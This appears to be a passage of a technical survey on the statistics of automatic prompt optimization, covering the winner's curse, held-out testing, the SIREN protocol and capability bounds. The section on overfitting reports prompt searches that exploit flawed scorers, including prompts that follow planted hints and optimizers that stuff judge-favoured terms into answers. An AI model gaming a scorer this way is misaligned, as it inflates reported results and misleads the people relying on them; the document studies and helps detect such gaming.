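The winning prompt was lucky in which tasks the search set contained. At temperature 0 the model gives nearly the same answers each time, so the prompt will solve the same tasks again, and only new tasks can reveal the luck. At higher temperatures the answers also vary by chance, and rescoring the prompt on the same tasks removes only that part of the luck.

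### The formula

Prompts usually do differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured scores then vary because of both these differences and chance, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4.5²), or 5.4 points. The best of 16 leads the average by 1.77 × 5.4, or about 9.5 points. Real differences account for 9/29 of the variance, or 31%, so about 3 points of that lead are real and 6.5 are luck.

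Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula for a search that compares several rewrites with the current prompt:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ + E[c]

- κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, where K is the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.
- σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores. Its square is s² + e², where s is the standard deviation of their true accuracies and e is the error that belongs to each candidate alone.
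- h² is s²/σ², the share of the variance that comes from real differences.
- c is the error that all the candidates' measured gains share, since they all face the same tasks and the same current prompt. E[c] is its average, which is zero on a fresh selection set.

In the example, the overstatement is 0.69 × 5.4 × 1.77, or about 6.6 points. The winner's lead is more trustworthy when the prompts' true accuracies vary more. If they had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, the overstatement would fall to about 3 points.

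Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of a parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. Hu and Tang checked that it also works for prompts. They scored rewrites on 600 held-out tasks, picked the best rewrite in each group using a small part of those tasks, and measured its lead on the rest. The formula predicted the real share of the lead with an average error of 6 percentage points. When they picked the winner on 16 tasks, between 1% and 51% of its lead was real, depending on the model and benchmark.

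### More candidates or fewer tasks

The next table applies the formula to equally good prompts that disagree on 20% of tasks. It gives the winner's expected inflation in points.

| Candidates | 16 tasks | 50 tasks | 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

The number of tasks affects the inflation more than the number of candidates does. Quadrupling the tasks halves it, while going from 16 candidates to 100 raises it by about 40%. Li and Long (2026) prove in *The Price of Choosing Examples* that the average inflation from choosing among M candidates on k tasks can't exceed √(ln M / (2k)). With 64 candidates and 64 tasks, that limit is 18 points.

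Inflation in real searches can be far below that. Li and Long scored 64 prompt recipes on Banking77, a benchmark that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types. When they chose the best recipe on 64 messages, its score was inflated by an average of 2.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.8 with GPT-4.1-mini, though the inflation exceeded 7 points in one draw in twenty. The recipes shared much of their error. They also differed a lot in quality, with error rates from 9% to 37% with Qwen, so a good recipe could win because it was better.

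*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) reports a larger effect, up to 8.8 points with 100 candidates and 100 tasks. It also finds that prompts written by a language model are more alike than hand-written or paraphrased ones, and estimates that a pool of over 100 prompts behaves like 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an effect of 8.8 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is at most 5 points, so the best of three or four independent draws would score only about 5 points too high.

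A search in several rounds has many more chances to benefit from luck. In Li and Long's analysis, the logarithms of the number of options in each round are added together, so choosing one of 4 rewrites in each of 20 rounds has the same upper limit on inflation as choosing once among 4²⁰ prompts, about a trillion. This is a worst case, and only experiments can show how much inflation occurs in practice.

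### What happens when a search reuses its tasks

Hu and Tang ran such experiments and wrote down the design and hypotheses in advance. Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, a model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four rewrites of the instruction. The program scored the rewrites on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The selection set contained 16, 64 or 256 tasks and stayed the same in every round of a run. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so no rewrite could copy from the selection set.

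The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct from 2024, and each generated its own prompt rewrites. Besides Banking77, the benchmarks were TREC, where the model sorts questions into 50 types, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives averages in points over eight runs, measured on 600 held-out tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Inflation: 16 tasks | 64 | 256 | Held-out gain: 16 tasks | 64 | 256 |
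|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection tasks, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher in the search than on held-out tasks; with 256, it scored 1 to 5 points higher. The drop from search to held-out score was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where p was 0.058. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

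The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two benchmarks. A more reliable score can't help much if the proposer rarely writes better instructions.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out tasks, including those the search rejected. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first-round rewrites scored higher than the one-sentence starting instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and benchmark, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger and newer proposers made little difference to these results.

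When most rewrites make a prompt worse, many of those that score higher than the current prompt do so by luck. Suppose a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current prompt, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will appear better 16% of the time, by an average of 2.6 points. The search will then adopt it as an improvement, even though it lowers true performance by 5 points.

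Hu and Tang also compared the formula, adjusted for this effect, with the changes that the searches accepted. With 16 tasks, first-round changes were overstated by an average of 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. The formula predicted individual settings poorly. On Banking77, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though that comparison included only four changes. Across all settings, inflation relative to the starting instruction with 16 tasks grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the second half of the search.

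### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A search that accepts too many rewrites that scored well by luck can require stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules. The first accepted a rewrite only if its lead was statistically significant. The second chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used earlier runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are and reduced each measured gain accordingly.

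None of these rules improved whole runs. With 16 selection tasks, the discounting rule ended 2.1 points below the keep-if-better rule on held-out tasks (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and the rule that split the set ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. The significance test lowered the score on TREC by 7 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. In those 16 runs it accepted three changes, compared with 41 for keep-if-better, so it rejected most of the real improvements along with the lucky ones.

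Yet when Hu and Tang tested single decisions, drawing 16 fresh tasks for each, the discounting rule beat keep-if-better by 0.8 points per decision. They think a whole run differs because of what they call lock-in. Once a search has accepted a lucky prompt, later rewrites have to beat that prompt's inflated score on the same tasks. This makes keep-if-better stricter without any discounting, but it also risks keeping a lucky prompt and rejecting a slightly better one.

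The evidence for lock-in is indirect. With 16 tasks, the search overstated the gains from changes accepted later in a run by 5.2 points, about half of what the formula predicts for fresh tasks. Drawing a new selection set every round should prevent lock-in, but in the one setting where this was tested, the search accepted twice as many changes and its held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. That comparison used only three runs of each kind.

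### GEPA and MIPROv2

Published optimizers have the same problem. Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer, both with reasoning turned off. They also ran their own loop again with Qwen3.5-4B in both roles. Some searches started from a one-sentence prompt, and others from a good prompt that an earlier search had found. "Reported" is the gain in points on the selection set, and "real" is the gain in points on 600 held-out tasks. The figures are averages over eight runs for the loop and five for GEPA and MIPROv2.

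| Search | Benchmark | Starting prompt | 16 tasks: reported | 16 tasks: real | 256 tasks: reported | 256 tasks: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | One sentence | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | One sentence | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | One sentence | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA | TREC | Good | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | Good | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
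| MIPROv2 | TREC | One sentence | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | One sentence | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Loop | TREC | Good | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop | Banking77 | Good | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

When GEPA selected prompts using sets of 16 tasks, the measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. The gap arose because the winning prompt scored 14.1 points above its true accuracy on those small sets, while the starting prompt happened to score 5.5 points below its own.

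The rows with a good starting prompt are more relevant to someone whose default prompt is already decent. When GEPA started from a good prompt and used 16 tasks, its reported gain was 25 points on both benchmarks, but its real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gains in the GEPA paper on separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine them.

A larger selection set reduced the overstatement in every row, but it didn't reliably find better prompts. GEPA's real gain on TREC was about 19 points with either size. The searches in GEPA's first three rows all had a budget of 1,000 scoring runs, and the small set left far more of that budget for new candidates. With 16 tasks, GEPA called its proposer for about 40 rewrites, compared with 3 to 5 with 256. In a longer search of 2,250 runs, GEPA had 91 prompts in its pool with 16 tasks and 9 with 256, but the real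 gains on TREC were still similar, at 18.5 and 19.0 points.

MIPROv2 writes its instructions before it starts choosing among them, so it shows the effect of better scoring on a fixed set of candidates. On TREC, scoring with the larger set raised the gain on new tasks from 5.8 to 11.4 points and gave a better result in all five runs, but it used 16 times as many scoring runs.

The formula only roughly predicts GEPA's overstatement. When the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size, probably because GEPA uses the selection set to decide which prompts to develop as well as which to return. Scoring the starting and final prompts on a small set of unused tasks gives an unbiased estimate, as the next section explains. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reporting protocol called SIREN for the same problem.

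Once a search has only good prompts left, the selection score may be a poor guide to which is best. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) compared the winners of ten GEPA configurations on 300 test tasks, using a GPT model and a Qwen model. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the selection and test scores were almost uncorrelated for both models. On HoVer, where the model looks for evidence, the correlation was 0.63 for the GPT model and −0.06 for the Qwen model. Ten prompts are very few for estimating a correlation, and winners tend to be close in quality, so these figures don't show that the selection score was useless earlier in the search.

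### Three problems called overfitting

People use "overfitting" for at least three problems: a prompt scores well by luck, it fits quirks of the tasks used to select it, or it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

| Problem | Score on new tasks from the same source | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky score | Falls to the prompt's true accuracy | The drop is about as large as the formula predicts, and the prompt contains nothing specific to the selection tasks |
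| Fitted to the selection tasks | Usually falls | The prompt contains details of those tasks, and deleting them lowers the selection score but not the held-out score |
| Exploits the scoring | Stays high | A second, sound measure doesn't improve, and the prompt often describes the exploit |

Hu and Tang's main experiments come close to isolating luck, because their proposer never saw the selection tasks. In many other searches the proposer does see them, so luck and fitting can both contribute. The losing candidates' scores can help to separate the two. In a single round, luck tends to inflate the winner's score, but the candidates' average should be about the same on new tasks, apart from any general difference in difficulty, which will also affect the default prompt's score. If the proposer has fitted its prompts to the selection tasks, the losers' scores will be inflated too.

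*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), an early study of models that are now obsolete, argues that such fitting does little harm when it raises all candidates' scores equally, because the ranking stays correct and the search still picks the best prompt. The winner's own score is still too high, however. In that study, accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher on the tasks used for the search than on test tasks.

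The gap was smaller in a more recent paper, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), where 17 rewritten prompts raised scores by an average of 7.9 points on the tasks used for the search and 5.2 on test tasks. The optimizer had seen its successes and failures on the search tasks, but its instructions forbade it to reuse their scenarios. The 2.7-point difference could come from luck, subtler fitting to the search tasks, or both.

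Fitting may be less common than people assume. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* tested for it by giving the proposer wrong answers to the training questions in searches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. If the prompts had mainly absorbed details of those questions, test accuracy should have dropped. None of the 12 comparisons across three benchmarks showed a significant drop. Half had only five searches per condition and could have missed even a large effect, but the other half had 30. The paper concludes that such searches mostly find the answer format and general advice, such as to reason step by step. The results from the deep-research agent described earlier also suggest limited fitting, since its prompts contained copied questions and answers but helped almost as much on new topics.

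In a worse failure, reported in *MAGE* (2026), GEPA searched with 30 training examples and its prompts scored 34.0% on test questions, while the unoptimized prompt scored 62.4%. Luck is an unlikely explanation if GEPA chose its prompts on those 30 examples. A prompt that was truly 28 points worse would have less than a 1% chance of outscoring the original on them, even if one prompt was right and the other wrong on half of them. *MAGE* attributes the loss to severe overfitting, but the two scores aren't enough to confirm this, because the prompts could instead have, for instance, spoiled the format of the answers.

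An ordinary held-out set can also fail to reveal some overfitting, because its tasks come from the same source as the selection set. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that keep their scores on such tasks but do worse on harder variants or related tasks. Detecting this problem requires testing prompts on tasks from a different source.

Testing a prompt on new tasks won't reveal that it exploits a flaw in the scoring program if the same program scores those tasks. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, demonstrated this with multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint to a wrong answer. The scoring program gave credit for following the hint. One of GEPA's prompts scored 0.86 on test questions with this program, but 0.40 when the researchers gave credit for correct answers instead. They built the flaw in on purpose, and in most runs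 they told the proposer to look for exploits, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

Biddulph and Carroll also found that prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain words. Deleting those passages lowered the flawed score and raised the true one. Reading the winning prompt is therefore an easy way to check for cheating, though in rare cases a prompt caused cheating without describing it.

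Accidental exploits also occur in ordinary work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search for better instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. One candidate prompt had replaced the whole rating guide with a placeholder, so the model produced no usable ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 each time. Compared with human ratings, those 3s had an average error of 0.92, while the original prompt's ratings had an average error of 0.96, so the search selected the prompt with the placeholder. In another case, a model judged whether explanations matched a reference. The optimizer inserted terms that the judge tended to reward into every answer, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no improvement in finding defects. Both results come from single runs on one practitioner's systems.

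More than one cause can also contribute to the same gap. Wahi reports a prompt that agreed with the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning but on only 51.9% of all 54, and attributes the gap to overfitting on a small set. Luck could explain part of it. The reference ratings may also have followed a different standard on most of the full set, because engineers had rated only 15 of the directories and a model had rated the other 39.

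## How can the real gain from a search be measured?

The simplest method is to score the default prompt and the final prompt on tasks that the search did not use. Luck on the selection set doesn't carry over to these tasks, so the difference between the two scores equals the real gain on average. The error in a single measurement depends mainly on the number of held-out tasks.

Hu and Tang tested this on the searches in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They compared several estimates of each search's gain with the gain on 300 held-out tasks. The table gives each estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error in points.

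| Estimate of the gain | Extra runs | 16 selection tasks | 64 selection tasks | 256 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search's own report | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Own report, reduced by the estimated share of luck | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Both prompts scored on 16 unused tasks | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Both prompts scored on 64 unused tasks | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Both prompts scored on 128 unused tasks | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

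When the search used 16 tasks to select a prompt, the measured gain was too high by an average of 10.8 points. Scoring the two prompts on 64 unused tasks removed that bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 runs, a tenth as many as the search had used to score candidates. But the average true gain in these searches was only 6.2 points, so the typical error was still nearly as large as the gain.

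With 256 selection tasks, the result reported from the search was closer to the true value than the result of a check on 64 unused tasks. The reported result was still 1.8 points too high on average, and averaging over many searches wouldn't remove that error.

### How many tasks does it take?

If both prompts answer the same tasks, let q be the share that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and Δ the true gain. The standard error of the measured gain over n tasks is

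√( (q − Δ²) / n )

Hu and Tang's errors fit this formula closely if q − Δ² is 0.17 for the searches with 16 selection tasks, after allowing for the error in the 300-task benchmark itself.

Solving for n gives the number of tasks needed. Suppose two prompts disagree on 15% of tasks and the gain is small enough to ignore Δ². A standard error of 1.5 points requires 0.15 / 0.015², or about 670 tasks. The prompts would disagree on about 100 of them. If the new prompt solved 60 of those and the old prompt solved the other 40, the gain would be 20 out of 670, or 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 6.

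Testing the two prompts on separate samples would require many more tasks. At an accuracy near 70%, reaching the same standard error would take about 1,900 tasks for each prompt.

A standard error of 1.5 points isn't enough to detect small gains reliably. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. These are the approximate numbers of tasks needed:

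| Tasks on which the prompts disagree | Standard error of 1.5 points | Detect a 5-point gain | Detect a 3-point gain | Detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 220 | 150 | 430 | 970 |
| 15% | 670 | 460 | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| 30% | 1,300 | 930 | 2,600 | 5,900 |

The DeBoP study used 100 test tasks. With that many tasks and a 15% disagreement rate, a gain would have to be about 10 points to have the same chance of being detected. A tester can estimate the disagreement rate before collecting any test tasks, because the search has usually recorded how both prompts did on the selection set.

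### Keeping the tasks unused

A held-out set stops being held out once someone changes the prompt in response to its results. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise researchers to keep the test examples strictly apart from the examples in their prompts. They also advise deciding in advance how accurate the labels need to be for the research, which gives researchers a reason to stop adjusting the prompt.

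Splitting tasks by identifier may not keep the search and held-out sets separate, since a dataset can contain the same question twice. After their study, Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions whose exact text appeared in both the 600-task held-out set and the pool used for the searches. Removing them hardly changed the results, but a dataset with more duplicates could give misleading results.

Both prompts should also run under the same conditions. Even at temperature 0, a model's answers can depend on which other requests the server is processing. In Hu and Tang's GSM8K runs, answers from the same starting prompt switched between right and wrong on up to 9.8% of tasks from one run to another, and its accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. Comparing a new prompt with an old score for the starting prompt could therefore show a gain of 3 points even if the new prompt is no better. When they scored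 the prompts again, each time in a single batch, a final prompt's score varied by only 0.7 points between repetitions.

### One prompt or the whole procedure?

A held-out test of one prompt estimates how well that prompt would do on new tasks. A company that has already run a search needs this estimate to decide whether to use the resulting prompt. For that decision, it doesn't matter that another search might have found a better one.

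When two models are compared using one prompt search each, repeating the searches can reverse their ranking. Suppose one search on model A finds a prompt that scores 82%, and one search on model B finds a prompt that scores 80%. If two more searches give 76% and 79% for A but 81% and 82% for B, the averages are 79% for A and 81% for B, which puts B ahead. The same can happen when comparing a small search budget with a large one.

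Xu and colleagues define the quantity that such comparisons need as

θ(B) = E[ score of p̂(B) on a new task ]

where p̂(B) is the prompt that a search with budget B returns. The average covers the choice of new task, the choice of selection tasks and the random choices made during the search. θ(B) is thus the expected score of the procedure "run this search, then use whatever it returns". Plotting it against B shows what a larger search buys.

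A precise estimate of θ(B) requires repeated searches as well as enough test tasks. Suppose repeated searches return prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test set adds a standard error of 1.5 points. The estimate from one search then has a standard error of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points, and an unlimited test set would reduce that only to 2. Averaging five searches with the original test set reduces the standard error from 2.5 to about 1.7 points, even if the error from the test set is the same for all five.

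The direct way to estimate θ(B) is therefore to repeat the whole search with different selection tasks and test every result. Nested cross-validation does this efficiently by dividing the tasks into several parts. Each part serves once as the test set, while a new search uses only the others. Xu and colleagues ran four searches for each of five parts, using Qwen3-8B on law questions. The 20 returned prompts averaged 32.4%. Repeating a search 20 times may be impractical when each search takes a lot of compute.

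### How SIREN works

Xu and colleagues designed SIREN to give an estimate and an interval after a single search. It works as follows:

1. Run the search and freeze a shortlist of the prompts it found. In the main tests, this was 6 or 10 prompts from a search that used 100 tasks.
2. Take a separate pool of evaluation tasks and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every shortlisted prompt on one half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
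4. Score the prompts on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in all, and average the results.
6. Calculate how much each task contributed to the final estimate. Multiply these contributions by random numbers from a bell curve, 2,000 times, and use the spread of the results to set the interval.

The weights in step 3 come from the softmax formula, which gives a prompt with score s a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). The temperature, τ, controls how much of the weight goes to the best prompt. (It is unrelated to the temperature that controls a model's word choice.) The weighted average is the expected score of a prompt drawn at random from the shortlist, using the weights as probabilities.

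Step 6 is called a multiplier bootstrap. A task can affect the weights when it is in one half and the held-out scores when it is in the other, so the calculation includes both effects. When Xu and colleagues left out the effect on the weights in simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 91.7% of the time. The method also uses the same random number for a task across all models and budgets, which keeps the advantage of testing them on the same tasks.

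SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven small open-weight models, most of them from before 2025. The two subjects, eleven models, two search methods and four search budgets gave 176 combinations. For each one, a reference value was calculated by applying SIREN's weighting rule to 100,000 random splits. The highest score on the shortlist exceeded this reference by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of the reference.

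### Is the best score really 1 to 3 points too high?

Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of reference. Xu and colleagues set τ to 1, which is very high for scores between 0 and 1. If two prompts score 0.40 and 0.30, their weights are 0.525 and 0.475. The weighted average is 0.3525, close to the plain average of 0.35 and far from the best score of 0.40. If one prompt scores 0.40 and nine score 0.30, the best prompt gets a weight of only 0.109, and the weighted average is 0.311.

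The reference is the score someone would get by picking a prompt almost at random from the shortlist. The best prompt would beat it even if every score were exact, and someone who has run a search would normally use the best prompt.

Another method they compared helps separate the two effects. It picks the best prompt on half of the tasks, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten random splits. The winner's curse doesn't inflate these scores, because each prompt is chosen and scored on different tasks. They were still about 1.0 point above the reference on average, compared with 1.85 points for reporting the best score, so more than half of the apparent optimism remains without the winner's curse.

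In an appendix, Xu and colleagues judge each method against its own target instead. For a method that picks the best prompt, the target is the expected score of the prompt it picks. The last column shows how often each method correctly indicated whether the search had beaten the default prompt.

| Method | Average error (points) | Average size of error (points) | Right about the default, out of 176 |
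|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on all evaluation tasks | +0.22 | 0.22 | 165 |
| Pick on one half, score on the other, once | −0.66 | 1.28 | 126 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | −0.44 | 0.56 | 148 |
| SIREN | −0.05 | 0.24 | 165 |

SIREN's advantage over reporting the best score disappears in this comparison. But the comparison favours the best score, because it treats each prompt's average on the actual evaluation tasks as its true score, so luck on those tasks doesn't count as an error. If ten equally good prompts disagreed on 20% of about 1,100 tasks, luck would raise the best score by about 1.5 points. The comparison is also unfair to the methods that split the tasks, because a prompt that scores above its overall average on one half must score below it on the other, which makes its held-out score look too low.

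Xu and colleagues got cleaner evidence of the winner's curse from a simulation in which all the prompts were equally good, so it didn't matter how a method weighted them. With 50 prompts and 500 tasks, the best score was 4.3 points too high on average, and the usual 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it about 95% of the time.

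The problem is therefore real, but the figure of 1 to 3 points doesn't measure its size. A lower temperature would bring SIREN's target closer to what people do with a search. At τ = 0.01, a prompt that scores 0.40 gets nearly all the weight over one that scores 0.30. But a lower temperature would also make the intervals less reliable when prompts are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the scores can then change which prompt is chosen. In simulations of near ties, always picking the best prompt gave intervals that contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

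SIREN also doesn't estimate θ(B), because it holds the shortlist from one search fixed. In one test on law questions, its estimate after one search was 35.0%, close to the 35.2% average for the prompts returned by ten searches. That agreement could be luck, because when Xu and colleagues compared the fixed shortlist's weighted score with the average from repeated searches on a separate set of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points.

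### Reusing scarce tasks

Setting aside several hundred tasks is hard when each one needs an expert to write or grade it. Cross-fitting makes better use of a small set. The tester splits the tasks into halves A and B, picks the best of several finished prompts on A, and records its score on B. The tester then picks on B, scores on A, and averages the two results. This uses every task for both selection and scoring, but never scores a choice on the tasks used to make it.

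If the two halves pick different prompts, the average describes the rule for choosing, not any single prompt. It may also be slightly lower than the score from choosing with the full set, since each choice rests on half as many tasks. Cross-fitting only the final choice works if the search didn't use any of these tasks. Otherwise the search has to run again for each half, as in nested cross-validation.

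Cross-fitting can also reveal whether a search missed a better prompt. Hu and Tang scored up to a dozen of the programs from each GEPA search on 600 held-out tasks and compared the best with the one GEPA had returned. With 16 selection tasks, the best led by an average of 4.9 points on TREC and 1.8 on Banking77. They treat these as lower bounds because they didn't score every program. But choosing the highest held-out score brings back the winner's curse. If 12 equally good programs disagreed on 20% of tasks, the top scorer would appear to lead the returned one by about 2 points. The Banking77 lead could therefore be chance, though the TREC lead is probably too large for that. Picking the best program on 300 of the tasks and measuring its lead on the other 300 would remove the bias.

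### Gains for the worst-off group

Some searches aim to improve a model's accuracy on whichever group of people or texts it handles worst. A common measure is the worst-group gain, which is the lowest group score with the new prompt minus the lowest group score with the default. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) shows that this number can overstate or understate the real gain.

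Their main task model was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from 2025. On CivilComments, it had to recognize toxic comments, which the researchers grouped by the identity mentioned, such as a religion or race. They compared the default prompt with 36 others: 25 from prompt searches and 11 one-line edits that changed how the model should treat unsure cases. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments.

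The best prompt had a worst-group gain of 1.9 points. To see what chance alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test comments 4,000 times and recalculated every prompt's gain. They subtracted each prompt's actual gain from its resampled gains, so that no prompt was better than the default on average, then recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the best prompt gained less than the best of 36 prompts would be expected to gain by chance if none were better than the default.

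This check works for any comparison of many prompts on one test set, and it needs no new model runs. It matters more for worst-group gains because each group contains only part of the test set, and the lowest of several noisy scores is also noisy. On all three benchmarks in the study, the best gain from chance alone was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set. Splitting the same examples into more groups also makes real effects harder to detect. MultiNLI is a benchmark about whether one sentence contradicts another. When Marchenko and Somov split its examples into ten random groups, the number of significant gains fell from 17 to zero, although the size of the effect hadn't changed.

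The worst-group gain can also hide a real improvement. On toxic comments in six languages, the model did worst in Amharic, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. One prompt raised this by 6.1 points, a significant gain. German then scored lowest, at 74.5%, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not significant. Reporting the gain for the group that was worst under the default prompt avoids this problem, because the search can't change which group that is.

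Four prompts found by the search had significant gains on the group that was initially worst. Marchenko and Somov tried them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the default prompt. None of the gains carried over to either model, and two of the prompts caused significant losses. Luck in choosing the prompts could explain gains that shrank towards zero, but not significant losses, so the search had probably fitted the prompts to Gemma in particular.

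## What does a searched score show about what a model can do?

Suppose a search finds a prompt with which the task model solves 140 of 200 held-out tasks. This shows that the model can solve about 70% of tasks of this kind when given that prompt. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because a worse result with another prompt wouldn't change what the model can do with this one. The model may be able to do better, since the search may have missed a better prompt and fine-tuning may bring out more ability than any prompt would.

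### Lower and upper bounds

Write A(p) for the model's true accuracy with prompt p. The best accuracy that any prompt could give is

A* = max over all p of A(p)

A held-out test estimates A(p̂), the accuracy of the prompt p̂ that the search returns. If the model gets 140 of 200 test items right, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the tester can be 95% confident that A(p̂) is at least 70 − 1.64 × 3.2, or about 65%. The same lower bound holds for A*, because A(p̂) ≤ A*. The score of p̂ on the selection set can't be used to calculate this bound, because it overestimates A(p̂) on average.

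The argument doesn't work in reverse. If the model fails all of 100 held-out tasks, A(p̂) is probably below 3%, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row only about once in twenty tries. But this puts no upper limit on A*. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025), a study of when reasoning models should give up on a question, uses "capability boundary" only for the line between questions a model solves and questions it doesn't under one fixed setup, and doesn't treat that line as an intrinsic limit.

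Some researchers want more than one successful prompt before they call something a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires good average performance over a range of prompts, with little change when the wording changes slightly. That standard is sensible for a product that has to work for everyone, but too strict for a test of dangerous capabilities, because someone who finds a single working prompt can save it and reuse it.

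Proving an upper bound would take an argument that covers every possible prompt. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) gives such arguments, one of which relies on a limit to how much information a prompt can convey. Suppose a user wants one of 1,024 equally likely tasks done, which takes 10 bits to specify, but the prompt can carry only 4 bits about which one. Any system will then pick the wrong task at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%, of the time, by a standard result called Fano's inequality. Ordinary prompts can run to thousands of words, so they have no such bottleneck and the theorem gives no useful upper bound for them. Testers therefore have to judge how strong the evidence from a failed search is.

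### When is a failed search good evidence?

A failed search is like a negative medical test, and its value depends on how often the test misses the disease. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has some ability. If the search would find the ability 90% of the time when it is there, then a failure lowers the probability to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

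If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 41%, which is hardly a change.

Testers rarely know this detection rate, but they can estimate it by running the same search on a comparable task that they know the model can do. If the search fails there too, its failure on the real task is very weak evidence that the model can't do that task.

Trying several methods also helps if they are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three methods would miss an ability half the time when the model has it. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight, and three failures lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 11%. If they always miss together, the first failure lowers it to 33% and the other two add nothing. Three searches that use the same proposer to rewrite instructions probably tend to miss together.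 A prompt search, repeated sampling and fine-tuning have less in common.

A third kind of evidence is a flat budget curve, meaning that larger searches no longer find better prompts. It is the weakest of the three because the curve also flattens when the search gets stuck.

### Agents that stopped too early

An experiment from June 2026 shows that a plateau can be misleading. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did a kind of prompt search. It wrote prompts for a smaller model that generated poems, and a judge with hidden preferences scored the poems. The agent could use a fixed number of scores, or labels, to learn what the judge liked. The researchers then measured how well its final prompt did.

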